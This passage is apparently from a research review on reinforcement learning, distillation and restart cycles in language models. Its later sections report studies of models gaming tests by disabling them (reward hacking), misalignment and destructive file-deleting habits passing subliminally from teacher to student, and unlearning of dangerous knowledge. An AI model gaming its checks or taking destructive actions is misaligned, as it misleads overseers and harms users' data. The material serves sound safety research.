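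In one run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When they raised the sampling temperature until the RL-trained model's entropy matched the base model's, the RL-trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain the base model's advantage well either. The researchers checked 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems that each model solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 from the base model and 23 from the RL-trained model.

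Du and colleagues found the same pattern on easier problems. Another small model got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. This was an easy test, since the original model already solved these problems on 23.5% of single attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reply that ordinary RL fails to extend a model's range because it learns nothing from problems that the model always fails. Each round of their method has three steps:

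1. Measure how many attempts the current model needs for each problem, up to 256.
2. Fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to ten problems that it rarely solves and ten that it just fails to solve.
3. Run RL on problems of suitable difficulty, then measure again.

After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 percentage points above that of the original models, whereas ordinary RL had lowered it by 0.5 points. The method alternates SFT and RL without a restart, because each round continues from the updated weights. However, the teacher supplied solutions that the model lacked, so the result does not show that RL alone extends the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier studies more favourable to RL. Some found improvements when they graded the reasoning as well as the final answer, and one found that long, carefully controlled RL can extend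 the range of problems a model solves.

PrefixRL is a stronger reply in one respect, because the solutions came from the model itself. Its pass@32 on the hard training problems kept rising while the alternatives mostly levelled off. But the original model must have been able to solve each problem occasionally, or the search would not have found a solution. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts one allows. Kim and colleagues calculate that failing all of 256 attempts shows only that the success rate is probably below 1.2%.

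The distinction is even harder to draw when a problem combines skills. Suppose a problem needs two steps, each of which the base model gets right 1% of the time. The model solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is about 2.5%. If RL on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model solves the problem a quarter of the time. By the usual measure it has gained an ability, although it could already perform each step.

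Yue and colleagues' results are convincing for the models they tested, but do not show whether a model trained in a longer or larger RL run could overtake its base model. One of their coding models had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

### What each view predicts for repeated cycles

If RL only sharpens, repeated cycles without outside help should raise pass@1 towards the base model's pass@256, with smaller gains each time, while pass@256 stays level or falls. Yue and colleagues found that, across six RL algorithms, the trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A restart could therefore find a much better policy without adding any new ability, so resolving whether RL only sharpens would not determine whether restarts work.

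On the opposing view, pass@256 can rise from cycle to cycle, because solutions learned in one cycle become building blocks in the next and problems the model could not solve before begin to produce rewards. Measuring pass@256 after every cycle, without outside solutions, would distinguish the two views better than the accuracy scores developers normally publish.

The teacher's source matters. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Kim and colleagues attribute such gains to new knowledge from the teacher rather than its style of reasoning. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a stronger teacher's answers, but only to problems the student could already solve at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on the 500 test problems rose from 60% to 68%, but the advantage disappeared over many attempts.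 A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers kept its advantage. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the base model.

DeepSeek's model was trained on about 800,000 examples and the other model on fewer than 30,000, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference. But a cycle in which the teacher is an earlier version of the student is more like the smaller experiment. Such a cycle filters out every problem that the teacher fails, and the teacher has little knowledge that the base model lacks.

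Such copying can even lose rare solutions. Kim and colleagues' base model solved 18 of the test problems only one to four times in 256 attempts. The student with the restricted training set no longer solved seven of these, and the RL-trained model no longer solved three. Chance alone would produce about three losses, since a problem solved twice in 256 attempts has a 13% chance of going unsolved in the next 256, but it is a less likely explanation for seven. Going back to the base model would recover these solutions, but SFT on answers that omit them may suppress them again.

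### Better weights or better conditions?

The strongest evidence for restarts comes from the game agents in XLand and AdA. Chen and colleagues' second batch and Liu and colleagues' repair of overtrained weights offer some support from language models. Yue and colleagues also measured a 40-point gap, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

A restart probably repairs less damage in a language model than in a game agent, because the student starts from the same pre-trained weights its teacher started from. Unless RL has damaged those weights, the student gains little from discarding the changes. Kim and colleagues got almost identical results with and without a reset, which suggests that short RL runs do little damage to small models. Much longer runs could do more, but their experiment did not test them.

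Better training conditions explain the language-model results at least as well as escape from a local optimum does. Researchers have got stalled models improving again with harder problems, a different learning rate or better examples, while keeping the old weights. Such changes are the more likely reason a stalled language model improves after a restart, until a restarted model beats an old one trained further under the same conditions.

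A local optimum is harder still to establish, since even AdA's result fits lost plasticity or poor early features equally well.

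## 2025 and 2026: which faults the new model inherits

A restart discards the teacher's weights, but the student can still learn faults from the teacher's answers. SFT teaches whatever behavior appears in the examples, including unintended habits. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a coding agent trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at software tasks used the same range of actions as its teacher, but with less variety.

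Developers can filter out faults they know to look for, as DeepSeek did with mixed languages. Checking the final answer misses many other faults, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *FACT-E* (2026), which describes a method for scoring reasoning, gives an example of two solutions with the same correct answer. The sound one scores 0.80, and the one with small logical errors scores 0.60.

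### Reward hacking in filtered examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a filter lets a few cheating examples through. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target number. It writes its solution in one file, and a test in another file checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass by disabling the test. Reward depends only on passing, but the researchers can calculate whether the arithmetic was right.

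The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. Six of the eight models tested did not learn to hack when trained with RL alone. After SFT on these examples, the six still almost never hacked, so a test at that point would have given little warning of what RL would do. RL then raised the hacking rate to 96% in Qwen2.5-7B, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

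When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the training data before SFT, Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked during RL. It solved about 78% of problems without hacking, more than with any other remedy they tried. Removing the hacks requires a way to check whether a solution meets the real goal, which many tasks lack.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that a model can still learn to hack when every hack has been removed from its training data. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test case was wrong. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the problem) told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the wrong one, which it did in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest solutions and checked them by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on 146 of these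 examples with the system prompt removed. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked more than before, but it hacked less when they left the system prompt in the training examples.

The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the honest solutions. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. With the system prompt removed, the student learned to think about the tests without being told to. Azarbal and colleagues did not train a model on the solutions alone, which would have tested this explanation directly.

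The tendency to hack can pass between different models. When other OpenAI models were trained on the same examples, GPT-4o hacked more than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less, but still more than when the system prompt stayed in.

These findings are consistent if the amount of hacking-related reasoning in the examples matters. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, so its honest solutions probably contained less such reasoning. This suggests that a teacher that learned to hack during RL could pass hacking on to its student through its honest answers. But Azarbal and colleagues used a prompt to produce the hacking, tested one kind of task, and do not think their mechanism explains why leading models hack today.

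### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A fault can also pass through examples in which a reader would find no trace of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*, a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Their experiments follow five steps, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) set out in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*:

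1. Give a model a trait, such as a love of owls, through a system prompt or fine-tuning. This model is the teacher.
2. Let the teacher write data that has nothing to do with the trait, such as lists of numbers.
3. Filter out anything that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining data, starting from the original model.
5. Ask the student neutral questions, such as its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student whose data came from a model without the trait.

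Cloud and colleagues found that students of teachers that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. Students of misaligned teachers, which had learned harmful behaviour, became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning that those teachers had generated. The researchers generally found no such transfer when teacher and student had different base models.

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect with 10,000 number lists per trait. In their most extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. But Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on lists from teachers that favoured them. A classifier could barely distinguish the lists of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones, so inspecting individual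 examples would be a poor defence.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher and takes a small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs moves in a direction aligned with the teacher's own training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the theorem in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*.

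A short calculation shows why. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ from the shared start. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output. A gradient step of size η on the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this move and the teacher's is

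Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. If Δ came from a small step that reduced some loss, the student's step reduces that loss too, unless the overlap is zero. The student needs none of the data behind that loss.

In a simple example, a network has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. The trait depends only on a, and the output on unrelated data is a + b. Training on the trait raises the teacher's a to 0.1, so its output on unrelated data also rises to 0.1. A student that learns to match this output moves both weights to 0.05 and acquires half the trait. If the student were wired differently, so that its output on unrelated data was b − a, matching 0.1 would move its a to −0.05, away from the trait.

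Cloud and colleagues also tested this in a small classifier with extra outputs that had no training target. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses this setup. A student trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs still learns something about the classification task, because both sets of outputs depend on the same inner layers.

A cycle that returns to the base model always meets the theorem's main condition, because the teacher's weights are θ_base + Δ and the student starts at θ_base. The theorem also requires Δ to be small, and it may not be after thousands of RL updates. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that a linear approximation around the weights before RL predicted RL-trained models' outputs well, so the theorem may describe such models better than the number of updates suggests. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested subliminal learning across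 cycles of RL and distillation.

### Transfer between different models

A shared start helps transfer but is not strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is required, but Tang and colleagues later found weak transfer between versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their pre-training data, or both. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did.

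| What teacher and student share | Students affected | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

These students learned from number lists. On-policy distillation removed most of the protection that a different base model gives. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's base model were not consistently more or less affected. This method gives the student more information than number lists do, because the teacher's probabilities can favour the word "bear" even where the text never mentions one. When Tang and colleagues limited the loss to the teacher's most likely tokens and excluded animal names, transfer from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia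 almost vanished, but some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests that the starting point matters more when a signal is carried by the inner layers than when it is carried by the output layers. A signal in the inner layers depends on how those layers were initialised, while different models can have similar output layers.

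Researchers dispute how often subliminal learning happens in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on the size of the added LoRA weights and disappeared when all of a model's weights were trained. It also depended on context. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues got transfer while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, so LoRA is not the whole explanation, but Nief and colleagues' results still suggest that the effect is fragile.

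### Misalignment and unsafe habits

The method that transmits harmless animal preferences can also transmit worse traits. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers about medicine or sport. These teachers gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of test questions on average, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The students started from the original model, as in a restart, and learned from the teachers on either varied harmless prompts or mathematics problems. Two methods used the teachers' answers to the varied prompts, with any misaligned answers filtered out.

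| Training method | Misaligned after varied prompts | Misaligned after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on its answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On-policy distillation transmitted the fault even though the student wrote all the text. In a separate test, filtering the student's misaligned answers out of training made no difference. Good behaviour passes from teacher to student in the same way. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, the students' behaviour returned almost to normal.

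By these figures, SFT passed on about 66% of the teacher's extra misalignment with varied prompts but only 25% with mathematics, even with six times as many mathematics examples. If every generation passed on the same share, 29% would remain after three generations with varied prompts and less than 2% with mathematics. A hidden fault would then tend to fade over repeated cycles unless RL renewed it. RL can renew reward hacking, which earns reward, but there is no obvious reason it would renew bad medical advice. This extrapolates from a single copying step, and the share might well change between generations.

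Agents can inherit unsafe habits too. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it carry out 400 safe tasks, such as listing files. They discarded every record containing a word such as "delete", "remove" or "purge", and trained a student on the rest. When a task allowed either a destructive or a harmless action, the student chose the destructive one first 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs, so the average is uncertain.

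Students of a harmless teacher trained in the same format also became more destructive, so part of this increase was a general effect of distillation. That part disappeared when agents could investigate before acting, but the inherited habit remained, and the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

The filter itself may have left a signal, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's records, depending on the run, but almost none of the control teachers'. Dang and colleagues warn that the selection of remaining records can carry information that no single record contains. Destructive choices also rose when the teacher was a Llama model and the student a Qwen model, so using a different model for the student did not prevent transfer.

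### Abilities that copying leaves behind

Copying can also get rid of faults. Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous ability from a model, a process called unlearning. The model stops showing the ability, but a little fine-tuning often brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a copy of such a model has the same weakness.

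Researchers pre-trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and copied the same probabilities learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the speed of learning depended on the starting weights even when behaviour was almost identical.

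Developers would not normally have an ideal teacher like the English-only model, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a network with random weights. Korean again became much harder to bring back, as did multiplication and division in a similar arithmetic experiment. The method can't repair damage that shows in the teacher's behaviour. In one test in *DUET* (2026), a student that fully copied a teacher that had unlearned too much also lost much of its general knowledge.

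Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

θ_start = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × N,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to replace. A larger α made the ability harder to recover but required more training to restore everything else. At its strongest, the method was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the computation. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, an α of 0.25 made knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks harder to recover, but the student scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained it too little, since the distillation data amounted to only 0.015% of the original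 pre-training text.

### Which student to choose

Hidden traits pass to the student in subliminal learning, but hidden abilities mostly stay behind in distillation after unlearning. This is probably because a teacher's love of owls is active while it writes and slightly changes its output probabilities, whereas a well-suppressed ability hardly affects them. The students in the main subliminal experiments also shared their teacher's starting weights, while the students that lost Korean most thoroughly started from random weights.

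The table applies these results to the possible students in a cycle. Its entries are inferences from small experiments, none of which included repeated RL.

| Student's starting weights | Active traits of the teacher | Abilities the teacher suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | Stay in the weights | Stay in the weights |
| The shared base model | Can pass through unrelated examples | Those from pre-training return; those from later training probably disappear |
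| Another pre-trained model | Usually pass more weakly through text, but can pass through probabilities | Depend on that model's own pre-training |
| Random | Probably pass weakly through unrelated text | Mostly disappear |

Returning to the base model leaves faults from pre-training in place and undoes later attempts to suppress them, so developers would have to repeat their safety training on each new student. It also keeps the shared starting point that makes subliminal learning easiest.

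A student from another model family does not share the teacher's starting point, but it can still pick up visible faults such as hacking-related reasoning. Starting the student from random weights gives the most protection against hidden abilities, but it discards the pre-training that a language model needs before RL can work at all. Partly randomising the weights is a compromise, though Lee and colleagues tested this only for unlearning, not as a starting point for further RL.
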